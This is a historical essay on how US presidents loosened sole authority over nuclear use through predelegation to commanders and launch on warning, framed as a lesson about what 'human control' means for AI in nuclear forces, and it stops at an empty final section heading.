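# Predelegation and Launch on Warning: How Nuclear Powers Loosened Human Control over Nuclear Use, and What That Suggests for AI

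## The rule that only the president decides

In the United States only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a policy that officials and scholars call sole authority. The president can consult advisers but doesn't need anyone's consent. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule such an order. *All the King's Weapons*, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle's 2025 history for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the written policy to 1948, and the Defense Department restated it to Congress in November 2024. The government carries out this policy through nuclear command and control, a large system of sensors, communications, people and procedures for deciding on, ordering and preventing nuclear use.

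In practice presidents loosened the rule. From the 1950s they authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies, a practice called predelegation. From the 1970s the war plan also allowed launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the first warhead lands. Under both arrangements officials could still say that humans controlled the weapons, and governments now say much the same about artificial intelligence in nuclear forces. How reassuring this is depends on what "control" means. The American case is the natural place to find out because the United States has released more of its nuclear record than any other nuclear power, as the historian Alex Wellerstein observes in *NC3 Decision Making* (2019).

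### How the president came to hold the decision

The atomic bombings of August 1945 did not follow the rule. On 25 July the Army's deputy chief of staff, Thomas Handy, sent General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces, a directive to drop the first bomb on one of four Japanese cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The second paragraph of the War Department's *Memo for General Carl Spaatz* provided for additional bombs to be delivered "as soon as made ready by the project staff". The directive did not require anyone to consult the president again before dropping a third bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, had approved the directive. President Harry Truman knew what was coming and did not stop it. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's part "one of noninterference".

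That changed on 10 August, the day after Nagasaki. Groves reported to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready for the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August, and Marshall wrote on the memorandum, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." Japan had offered to surrender early that day. Truman told the cabinet that the war would go on at its present intensity but without more atomic bombs. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

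Knight-Boyle treats Marshall's note as the first invocation of presidential control. It is a limited one, because the words are Marshall's, they cover only one bomb and one enemy, and they left the movement of the weapon to the Army. The George C. Marshall Foundation, in *Not to Be Released ... Without Express Authority from the President* (2023), recounts that Groves and Marshall had agreed to hold the shipment until 13 August to give Japan time to surrender. When the deadline came, Groves could reach neither Marshall nor Stimson, and neither he nor Handy felt he had the authority to delay any longer. The default was still to proceed toward use, so Groves had to exceed his instructions to hold the material back. He did so anyway, and asked Handy to let Marshall know.

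A year later Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which transferred the bombs, the factories and the material for making more from the Army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members with the Senate's consent. Under Section 6, the commission could produce bombs only with the president's consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year, and the president could direct it to hand bombs over to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required. This clause, which survives almost unchanged in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, governs custody, meaning who physically holds the weapons. The Act does not specify who may order their use.

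Truman's officials read more into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 than it said. The White House declared that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb", and a State Department paper of April 1951 also attributed the power to a statute. This reading had some basis while the bombs were in civilian vaults, because a president who alone could release them did control their use. But from the Eisenhower administration onward, the military obtained custody of nearly every weapon in the stockpile, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry in The President and the Bomb, a reference collection that Wellerstein helped to write.

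Truman saw custody as a means of control. In the summer of 1948, with Soviet forces blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal wanted the military to take over the bombs. Truman answered on 15 July that he meant to keep the decision to use them in his own hands and did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" choosing the moment to drop one. The bombs of the time had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. Six days later Truman heard both sides at a meeting and refused the transfer. He told the meeting that the bomb wiped out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon.

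The written rule followed on 16 September 1948, when the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on defence and foreign policy, adopted the conclusions of *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*. The paper, usually cited as NSC-30, left the decision to use atomic weapons in war to "the Chief Executive when he considers such decision to be required".

That sentence is famous, but NSC-30's main recommendation was to decide nothing else about using atomic weapons. NSC-30 argued that nobody could foresee a future war well enough to prescribe or forbid their use beforehand, and that "a prescription preceding diagnosis could invite disaster". It added that open debate might put a moral question before the American public too early, and that any hint of reluctance might tempt the Soviet Union to attack. So the council declined to settle in advance whether, when or in what circumstances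 the United States would use atomic weapons, while the armed forces went on planning to have them.

The council also set no procedure. NSC-30 does not require the president to consult anyone or obtain a second signature, and it does not bar him from delegating the authority. Yet its drafters plainly expected him to decide in light of the circumstances at the time. Dwight Eisenhower's advance instructions, which began in 1956, were decisions about circumstances that had not yet arisen. They are compatible with the letter of the famous sentence, since a president chose to issue them, but they fit poorly with the reasoning around it.

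### A policy without a statute

Sole authority still rests mainly on policy. Wellerstein finds no American law that sets a procedure or an authority for nuclear use, and the text of the 1946 Act supports this. The usual legal argument relies on the Constitution instead. Article II makes the president commander in chief, and the Congressional Research Service regards authority over nuclear use as inherent in that role. But Article I gives Congress the power to declare war and to make rules for the armed forces. According to Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control*, most legal experts think Congress should decide the structure and equipment of the forces and the president should make tactical and custodial decisions, but the line between the two is not always clear.

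Wellerstein thinks officials built the constitutional case afterwards, to justify an existing practice. The documents support this view, at least on the origins of the rule. Neither Marshall's note nor NSC-30 contains an argument from Article II; the people who wrote them were thinking about Japan's surrender and, later, about Moscow and public opinion. John F. Kennedy took a similar view. In a late 1962 conversation quoted in the National Security Archive's *Bill Clinton-Boris Yeltsin Discussions of the Nuclear Football* (2018), he remarked that there was no logical reason why the president should have this decision, but "history had given him this power".

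Because the rule is presidential policy, the president who set it or a later one can relax it in secret and without a vote in Congress. Brookings notes that past presidents have occasionally delegated the authority to order nuclear use, and that federal law allows a president to create chains of command other than the standard one. If the power inherently belongs to the commander in chief, the case for delegation is arguably stronger, since commanders ordinarily act through subordinates. The Congressional Research Service has treated the question of whether Congress could limit the power as unresolved.

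Presidents were far less willing to share the decision with allies. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington in December 1950 to seek a written promise of consultation, Truman said only that he hoped the bomb would never be needed and that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Eisenhower later accepted a procedure for joint decisions with Britain, but with an escape clause that made it depend on the circumstances at the time. Presidents resisted any binding foreign check on their power to order nuclear use, but within a few years they delegated part of that power to their own officers.

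### Always and never

Truman's rule was meant only to prevent use. After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, American planners increasingly needed command arrangements that would also guarantee use during an attack if the president ordered it. Specialists call the conflict between these aims the always/never problem, because nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Wellerstein defines positive control as the president's exclusive ability to give the order, and negative control as everyone else's inability to use the weapons without it.

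When there is plenty of time, the two demands hardly conflict, because a government can keep its bombs in a civilian vault and fetch them if war comes. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber force, planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war, so fetching bombs from a vault would have added little delay. But a government that fears a surprise attack has to keep its weapons assembled and ready with the forces, which puts them within reach of more people who might use them without an order. By 1957 the command had cut its preparation time to two hours.

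Safeguards, such as a rule that two people must act together or a lock that opens only with a code from elsewhere, make unauthorised use harder. But each also adds something that can fail when a genuine order arrives, and Wellerstein notes that military commanders at times resisted them for that reason.

Sole authority worsens the conflict because every order has to come from one person. If the first Soviet bomb destroyed Washington and nobody but the president could order a launch, the surviving forces would have no authorised way to retaliate. An enemy who knew this would have a reason to strike Washington first. The presidency would pass to a successor, but the successor might also be dead, unreachable or unprepared. Eisenhower had an aide with emergency papers accompany Vice President Richard Nixon, but according to the National Security Archive, Kennedy made no such arrangement for Lyndon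 Johnson.

A country can prepare in several ways for an attack that might kill the president or cut off communications. The president can authorise someone else in advance to order a launch, which is predelegation. The president can order a launch on warning, while still alive and able to communicate and while the country's missiles are intact. Or the country can plan for ride-out, which means absorbing the attack and then retaliating with whatever survives. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became a leading analyst of nuclear command, and William Perry, a former defense secretary, have argued that the United States should rely on ride-out. Ride-out works only if enough weapons, and some means of commanding them, survive the attack.

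How quickly the president must decide depends on the weapons. American nuclear forces consist of bombers, submarines that carry ballistic missiles, and intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines closer to the American coast might take half that. Detection, assessment, the call to the president, the decision and the launch must all fit within that time. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts, after subtracting the time for the mechanical steps, estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

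Bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis, and submarines at sea might well survive an attack, so neither forces such a quick decision. Most of the pressure to launch on warning comes from the silos, which cannot move to escape an attack, and from the fear that the same attack would cripple the command system. Missiles in silos can launch about two minutes after their crews receive an order, and nobody can recall them.

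### Three claims inside "human control"

Human control over nuclear weapons can mean any of three things. The first is that only the president, an elected civilian, can order their use. The second is looser: no weapon is used until a person, of whatever rank, authorises it. Writers on automated systems call this having a human in the loop. The third is that whoever decides has enough time and sound information to weigh the decision, and could realistically decide the other way.

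If the president decides, a human decides, but the decision may still not be deliberate. Ronald Reagan wrote in a memoir of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope, and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time. Conversely, a general in the field with good intelligence and a week to think could decide with great care without the president. Truman and the drafters of NSC-30 had no need to distinguish between a presidential decision, a human decision and a deliberate one. They wanted the president to decide partly because they expected the president to take more care than an officer would, and in 1948 there would have been time to do so.

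Predelegation weakens the claim that the president decides. The president settles beforehand, in general terms, what sort of emergency would justify nuclear use, and an officer later judges whether such an emergency has arisen. Launch on warning weakens the claim that the decision is deliberate. The president still gives the order, but within minutes and based on sensor data, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. Under both arrangements, a person gives the order and other people carry it out, so a government could adopt both and still truthfully say that its nuclear weapons are under human control.

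The division is imperfect. An officer with predelegated authority may also be under attack and have no more time than a president would. The time pressure also depends on who starts the process. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. In the second kind, the president does not have to decide before an incoming missile lands. How much of the decision stays with the president under predelegation depends on how narrowly the instructions define the emergency, how hard the officer must first try to reach the president, and which officers receive the instructions.

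## Eisenhower's advance instructions to commanders, 1956 to 1960

Advance authority to use nuclear weapons entered American policy in NSC 5602/1, the National Security Council's statement of basic security policy of 15 March 1956. One paragraph treated nuclear weapons as part of the ordinary arsenal, for use in general war and in smaller operations "as authorized by the President". A month earlier the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had written to the defense secretary about presidential authorisation. Eisenhower took note of their memorandum and, according to The President and the Bomb, approved the paragraph with a new final sentence: "Such authorization as may be given in advance will be determined by the President."

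The new sentence kept the decision with the president but let him make it before a war began, which NSC-30 had declined to do in 1948. Another paragraph of NSC 5602/1 required the government to consult allies before using nuclear weapons only if there was time and nobody had attacked the United States or its forces. Nearly every emergency in the later instructions was exempt from that requirement.

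### Air defence

Eisenhower first used the new wording within five weeks, for weapons meant to shoot down bombers. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised him to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. Anti-aircraft weapons often missed fast, high-flying aircraft, but a nuclear blast could destroy them without a direct hit. The panel also wanted the military to have "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads", because once radar detected a raid there would be too little time and too much confusion to get the president's permission.

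On 18 April 1956 Eisenhower approved the Authorization for the Expenditure of Atomic Weapons in Air Defense, in which "expenditure" meant firing. It applied to air attacks on the United States and its territories, and to those in the coastal zones where approaching aircraft must identify themselves. Detailed procedures followed on 7 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. The Genie, a nuclear rocket for fighters to fire at bombers, became operational a few weeks later, on 1 January 1957.

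The Killian panel thought the danger to people on the ground was slight because the warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. It estimated that firing all of them would release about as much energy as a single strategic bomb. But air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of American nuclear weapons in 1961, according to research by the historian Christopher Bright presented in the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010).

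The air-defence authority soon became public. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded continental air defence, told *U.S. News and World Report* that he could fire at a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody", although he would probably be on the telephone when the weapon went off. The interview drew little reaction until Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* cited it in October 1958. The Defense Department then issued stricter rules against discussing the subject.

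The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how the warheads supplied to a site could limit its commander's later choices. The Joint Chiefs restricted air defences around Florida to conventional warheads unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. The Army battalion sent to Florida carried conventional warheads on all 72 of its Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missiles. But when a general in the Joint Chiefs' war room asked about the other Nike-Hercules sites across the country, he learned that most of their warheads were nuclear. His staff counted 34 sites with two conventional warheads each. Commanders at those sites who wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons would have had very few other missiles to fire.

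### The Authorization of May 1957

Shooting down a bomber off the American coast was the easiest case to approve in advance. State and Defense Department officials spent the following winter on harder ones, including attacks on American troops overseas and the destruction of Washington. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, describes a version from 6 February 1957 under which a commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. Wellerstein considers the qualifying circumstances very broad, since a hostile attack almost anywhere would have met them.

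The draft barred commanders from using nuclear weapons against a minor attack or to defend minor forces. They could use only the size and number of weapons that the defence required, could strike only the military targets it required, and had to report to the president immediately afterwards. The officer under attack had to judge how these rules applied, and the president would learn what he had decided only after the weapons had gone off.

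Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had to decide whether to agree. On 15 May, Smith and Bowie (1957) advised him in *Use of Nuclear Weapons* to accept advance authority for the head of the Strategic Air Command in case a nuclear attack cut off communication with the president. Gerard Smith, Dulles's adviser on atomic energy, understood what using that authority could mean, because he had recently had to explain to Dulles that successful American bomber strikes would kill tens of millions of Russians.

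Eisenhower approved the wider Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons on 22 May 1957. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, later wrote in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* that the provisions added to the air-defence authority covered attacks on the United States from the sea, attacks by Soviet or Chinese bloc forces on American forces abroad or in international waters, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces, such as the Seventh Army in Germany.

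None of the new authority took effect until the Defense Department had written implementing instructions, the State Department had agreed to them, and Eisenhower had approved them. That took at least twenty months, largely because Eisenhower kept sending the drafts back.

### Eisenhower edits the drafts

Dulles brought his objections to the White House on 27 June 1958. He mentioned the political advantage of being able to say that the president kept control of nuclear weapons, but did not press the point. He was more worried about allies. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) recounts his fear that the instructions would leak and that allied governments would respond by restricting nuclear use or even trying to expel American forces. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the same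 month, Dulles also described the opposite concern, a growing suspicion in Europe that the United States would not start a nuclear war on behalf of another NATO country once Soviet missiles could reach American territory.

Eisenhower's answer was to keep the instructions secret. Only six or seven top commanders would read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower also told the meeting that delegating authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though in the same discussion he accepted that the need for a fast response might require "greater delegation". He had already accepted that some officers would hold the authority, but he was uneasy about how far down it should go.

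The meeting ended in a compromise on allies. The Defense Department would rewrite the instructions so that no commander could use nuclear weapons in violation of an agreement with the host country. The State Department would review those agreements and try to change any that hindered American forces from defending themselves. When Lay compared the new draft with the old one, he noticed that one passage was weaker. It had required the consent of the country whose territory was involved, but now required only compliance with applicable agreements, "if any", so a government without an agreement no longer had a say under that passage. Eisenhower had no objection to the change.

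Eisenhower was much less relaxed about the military language. On 10 September 1958 his national security adviser, Gordon Gray, flew to Newport, Rhode Island, and spent an hour and a half going through the draft with him. The State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray* is the best evidence of what Eisenhower thought he was signing. The draft gave a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American harbour as an example of an attack that could justify nuclear use. Eisenhower emphatically rejected this example. He said there were other ways to deal with a submarine, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea, presumably meaning that the United States did similar things itself.

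Eisenhower then refused to accept the draft as written because it allowed retaliation without specifying how a commander would authenticate the report of an attack. He spoke at length about the danger of launching nuclear strikes on a mistaken report, and cited Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which had led some listeners to believe that Martians were invading. A commander had to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. Eisenhower also insisted on personally approving each commander who would hold the authority to retaliate, rather than letting the Defense Department choose them.

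Eisenhower narrowed the instructions in two more ways. He did not want an attack on American forces overseas to authorise a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union unless the continental United States was also under attack or threat. He also added the word "clearly" to the general rule, so that commanders could act only when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly did not permit a decision by the president.

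Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the revised draft on 19 December 1958, at a meeting that first took up a plan to disperse more nuclear weapons to the forces. Eisenhower said he felt that control over the weapons was slipping. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, conceded that dispersal reduced control but said that weapons kept elsewhere might not arrive in time. Eisenhower approved the dispersal plan. When the group turned to the instructions, he asked whether they applied only if the enemy used nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Gray replied that they covered any attack, "nuclear or non-nuclear", that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

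Eisenhower kept testing this answer. If a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, he asked, would the commander decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet? He cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war. In a fight with China, he thought, American forces might hit the bases that threatened them but should not go on to strike Chungking "with big weapons". Gray said that a commander would retaliate only enough to remove the local threat. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, added that the paper set out principles and that each commander's separate instructions would cover such cases. Eisenhower dropped the subject but kept the paper for further study instead of signing it.

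Eisenhower approved the general Instructions for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons early in 1959, subject to revision, and kept revising them until 12 May 1960. On 2 November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had replaced Quarles as deputy defense secretary, that he did not want the language "giving license" to use nuclear weapons and that he wanted to approve any further guidance on how commanders should obtain the government's consent. He also asked Gates to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions. The Joint Chiefs' versions for individual commanders date from around December 1959, which is why some accounts put Eisenhower's approval at the start of that year and others at the end.

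### What the instructions allowed

The clearest outline of the system is the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a one-page description that McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, wrote in September of that year. The rules then in force were basically the same as Eisenhower's. The summary covers four emergencies, which fall into three tiers because the two defensive ones followed the same rule.

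| Emergency | Duty to contact the president | Permitted targets |
|---|---|---|
| Air or space attack on the United States, or an imminent missile attack from the sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Major assault on major American forces abroad or at sea | "Every effort consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |
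| Nuclear attack on the United States | Every effort | The Soviet Union, in a strategic attack |

Nuclear use against incoming bombers would have been close to automatic, though an officer still had to decide whether the aircraft were hostile and whether he had time to call. Before retaliating, a commander had to do everything possible to reach the president. The wording of the rule for forces abroad left the most room for interpretation. A commander could stop trying to reach the president, even if communications had not failed completely, once he judged that further effort would endanger his command.

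The heads of the large joint commands, including the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command, held the authority. If the United States came under nuclear attack and neither the president nor a successor could respond, the secretary of defense could also order retaliation. Eisenhower did not want the top commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval. According to the National Security Archive, he had the commander of the Seventh Army in mind. Sub-delegation nevertheless became a problem in the Pacific.

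The 1960 text also narrowed what counted as an attack on American forces. It excluded minor incidents and required Soviet or Chinese forces to strike "major" forces "with the evident intention of rendering them militarily ineffective" (quoted in National Security Archive 2001). According to Burr, the text's examples included missiles, bombing or strafing against a major force, and a major assault on an area such a force occupied in foreign territory. Apart from the mention of missiles, the examples did not distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones.

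Each commander's authority was temporary. Under the instructions for the bomber force, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, it lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting for the president. The same document required commanders to ensure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The Atlantic commander had to warn his bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A president who regained contact could therefore still stop some of the attack, although he could not recall missiles.

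One passage in the Atlantic instructions is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand in September 1958 that a commander know in fact that an attack had occurred. The commander had to identify in advance every possible means of communication and try them all. If he established that communications were impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Inferring an attack from silence is reasonable if every link fails at once in a severe crisis, but storms, sabotage, jamming and equipment faults can also cause silence. The text on either side of the passage, which the government has withheld, may have required more evidence. Burr also cautions that these commanders' versions are incomplete and that later ones may have replaced them.

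### A conventional attack in Germany

Suppose that in the summer of 1960 Soviet tank divisions had crossed into West Germany using only conventional weapons, begun to overrun the Seventh Army, and cut the European commander's links to Washington. The assault would have met the definition of an attack because it was major, targeted a major American force in foreign territory, and was plainly meant to put that force out of action. Gray had confirmed to Eisenhower that the definition covered conventional attacks.

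The commander would then have had to try to reach the president, as far as he could without losing his command. With communications links down and the front collapsing, he could have met this requirement quickly. He would also have had to comply with any agreement with the host government, because his instructions, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe*, made the defence of American forces subject to such agreements. Apparently no such agreement restricted him in West Germany. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) describes a State Department survey of July 1961 that placed West Germany among the territories where the United States faced "no limitations" on nuclear use. Using bases in Britain, however, required the prime minister's agreement.

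So the text allowed the European commander to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons on his own authority, and Burr reads it the same way. The commander could have struck the advancing divisions. He could also have struck the forces behind them in Eastern Europe, because Quarles had told Eisenhower that pursuit was allowed into any territory except the Soviet Union. He could not have struck Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack.

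That last limit was the most important one, but it depended on knowing what had happened in America, and a commander without communications would not have known. If his instructions contained the same passage as the Atlantic commander's, the loss of communications that allowed him to use nuclear weapons in Germany might also have allowed him to assume an attack on the United States, which would have lifted the limit on striking Soviet territory. Most of the European instructions are still redacted, so nobody outside the government can tell whether they closed this gap. Even if they did, the war would have stayed limited only if Soviet leaders saw nuclear explosions across Eastern Europe and chose not to escalate. At the time, they publicly dismissed the idea of a limited nuclear war.

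### Why Eisenhower accepted the risk

The instructions give the failure of communications, a serious concern by the mid-1950s, as the reason for delegating. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history commissioned by the Defense Department, reports that by 1953 officials increasingly doubted whether the national leadership would survive a surprise attack. During the rest of the decade the Strategic Air Command put more and more of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, and the intercontinental missile appeared in 1957. On his last full day in office Eisenhower had his staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, show John F. Kennedy the book of advance authorisations, which were meant to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise".

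The fear that the president might be dead or unreachable explains the authority to retaliate better than the authority to defend troops abroad. If Soviet tanks had attacked in Germany, the president would probably have been alive in Washington, but the concern was that American forces might lose the battle before he could decide. American and NATO plans of the period relied on using nuclear weapons early in a major European war. Advance authority for the European commander fitted those plans, although Eisenhower had reservations about answering a conventional attack this way.

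According to Bundy, Eisenhower also believed that the decision to use nuclear weapons was a "very much less serious matter" when they would hit only military forces. This belief made defensive use easier to justify, and it explains why commanders had so much freedom in the upper atmosphere and on the high seas, where few civilians would die. It would have done little to justify nuclear use in Germany, where hostile forces would have been moving through towns.

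Finally, Eisenhower was confident that the top commanders would not exceed their instructions. He had dealt with many such men when he was the Allied commander in Europe. Burr argues that Eisenhower could tolerate the remaining danger because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. If the Soviet Union never launched a major attack, the instructions would never be used. But this reasoning does not cover accidents or misread signals, which had worried him at Newport.

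### How loose the instructions were

The political scientist Peter Roman called the policy "Ike's Hair Trigger" in the title of a 1998 article. He asked why elected and appointed civilians would give up some of their control over nuclear weapons and live with the added danger. William Burr, who directs the National Security Archive's nuclear documentation project and obtained many of the records, describes Roman's article as the basic study of Eisenhower's decisions, but he stresses the instructions' limits. He argued in a 1998 piece for the Archive that they were not a blanket authorisation and that presidents wanted them partly to keep a clash overseas from becoming a general nuclear war.

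Burr is right about the wording. Roman wrote just before the fuller releases of 1998, and the texts released since then contain many restrictions, several in Eisenhower's own words. A general in Germany could not lawfully answer a border skirmish with nuclear weapons, or bomb Moscow because his army was losing. "Hair trigger" describes the air-defence rules fairly well, but it describes the rules for attacking the Soviet Union poorly.

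Yet an officer who might be frightened or misinformed would have had to apply most of the restrictions himself. He would have decided whether the assault was "major", whether the enemy's intention was "evident" and whether he had tried hard enough to telephone. Eisenhower's edits made the standard stricter but gave no one else the power to enforce it in the moment, and the dispersal plan he approved in December 1958 put more weapons within the commanders' reach. Roman's question therefore still applies after the later releases, because although Eisenhower had settled the policy with unusual care, someone else would still have decided in an emergency whether to start using nuclear weapons.

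The retaliation rule also authorised a far larger attack than the word "retaliation" suggests. Under the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) for nuclear war, which took effect in April 1961, the alert force alone had more than 1,700 weapons, and the Joint Chiefs estimated that it would cause about 80 million Soviet casualties. Burr has pointed out that massive use in an initial attack was inconsistent with instructions meant to help presidents avoid such a catastrophe. How such an attack fitted with the instructions remains unclear. In 1968 Johnson's advisers judged the retaliation provisions dangerous enough to rewrite.

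### What the government still withholds

Outsiders knew something of the policy well before the documents were released. A November 1977 newspaper story, Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, reported that Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command for the government, told a news conference he had seen written authority for the Pacific commander in Eisenhower's handwriting. Historians began writing about predelegation in the early 1980s. The first documents appeared with the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), many with large passages missing. Later that year a government appeals panel released the complete Authorization of May 1957. In April 2001, after requests dating back to 1989, it released most of the Instructions.

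Some important passages are still withheld. Censors removed the details of who was allowed to know about the Instructions. The State Department's published copies of the commanders' versions are missing whole pages, including most of the operational limits, and the European commander's copy lacks even its subject line. Quarles had told Eisenhower that the commanders' versions would deal with torpedoed carriers and incidents like the *Panay*. When the appeals panel considered the Instructions in 2001, the Defense Department's representative apparently objected to releasing the rest because some of the text related to war plans still in effect.

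## The instructions under Kennedy and Johnson, 1961 to 1968

Eisenhower wanted only a handful of senior commanders to hold the advance authority, and nobody below them to read the instructions. In the Pacific, the authority seems to have spread further while he was still in office. The main witness is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1959 he was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. RAND lent him to a Navy team studying how nuclear orders would reach American forces in the Pacific. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded those forces, let the team "talk to anyone, see anything". Over two years they visited his command posts from Hawaii to Guam, Tokyo and Taiwan.

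### Ellsberg's findings in the Pacific

According to Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Felt had passed his authority down to subordinates, who could act on much the same terms as Felt himself if they could not reach their superiors in a crisis. Communications between Washington and Hawaii failed about once a day on average, and so did those between Hawaii and the western Pacific. Most of these outages would have been harmless, but one during a crisis like the 1958 confrontation with China over the Taiwan Strait could have left several officers at once to judge for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons.

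At Kadena air base on Okinawa, Ellsberg saw single-seat fighter-bombers on alert with 1.1-megaton hydrogen bombs, each about half as powerful as all the bombs of the Second World War combined. The pilots practised at least once a day and could be ready to take off in ten minutes. More than a thousand such aircraft were on airfields and carriers within range of the Soviet Union and China. They were under the regional commanders, not the Strategic Air Command.

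Ellsberg's most alarming interview took place at Kunsan, a small base in South Korea. The major in command had 12 of these aircraft, according to the 1977 newspaper story in Papers Past, though Ellsberg later put the number at ten. Other bases could launch their aircraft on an alarm under a procedure called positive control, in which pilots flew to a rendezvous point, circled, and came home unless they received an order to attack. The major's orders did not allow him to launch even under positive control, because Kunsan was so close to communist territory.

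The major told Ellsberg that he would launch anyway if he thought the planes were in danger, because a commander had to protect his men. Ellsberg asked what the pilots would do if they reached the rendezvous point and heard nothing. Ellsberg told The Real News Network that the major thought they would come back, or at least "most of them". The major then added that if one plane went on to its target, "they might as well all go".

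### How well the testimony stands up

Ellsberg said in 1977 that Eisenhower had delegated authority to commanders and that Kennedy and Johnson had kept the arrangement going. Documents that began to appear two decades later confirm this central claim, but he is working from memory on the details. He copied his notes on nuclear planning along with the Pentagon Papers and meant to publish them after his trial. He told Fresh Air in *'Nuclear War Planner' Reflects On The Cold War* that his brother hid them in a rubbish dump, which a tropical storm scattered in the summer of 1971. The lost notes might have confirmed what he heard from Felt's officers.

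The record of Eisenhower's meeting on 19 December 1958 shows that sub-delegation was already a concern. One censored passage in the State Department's version refers to permission the Joint Chiefs would have to grant, "with Presidential approval in each case". If Felt acted on his own, he went against the president's wish to approve any sub-delegation himself. He may have had consent, because the Authorization of May 1957 allowed the authority to go as far down as the commanders of numbered fleets and air forces, which would have included the commander of the Seventh Fleet in the western Pacific but not a major at an air base.

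Ellsberg, a civilian consultant in his late twenties, learned about the delegation by asking questions in the field, so by 1960 Eisenhower's secrecy rule had broken down in at least one command.

Under the instructions for other commands, the daily outages that Ellsberg described would not have been enough for an officer to use nuclear weapons. The Strategic Air Command's version, published by the State Department, allowed retaliation only after procedures approved by the president had confirmed that a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred". The Atlantic commander had to try every means of communication before he could assume an attack. Felt's version is not among the three that the government released in 1998, so his wording may have been looser. Even under strict wording, an officer who believed a false report of an attack could not have checked it with Hawaii during an outage.

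By 1968 some delegation below the commanders was official. That November the Pentagon sent the commanders new instructions. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes how the instructions for four commands (continental air defence, the Strategic Air Command, the Pacific and Europe) covered the transfer of the commander's "personal authority" if he was unavailable. On its face the provision is narrower than what Ellsberg described, since it names a successor for a commander who is dead or missing, whereas Felt's subordinates could reportedly have acted while he was alive in Hawaii and merely out of contact. It doesn't prove anything about 1960, but the reasoning is the same. Presidents had delegated in case nobody could reach them, and the Pentagon then had to plan for nobody being able to reach the commander either.

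### What the major at Kunsan could do

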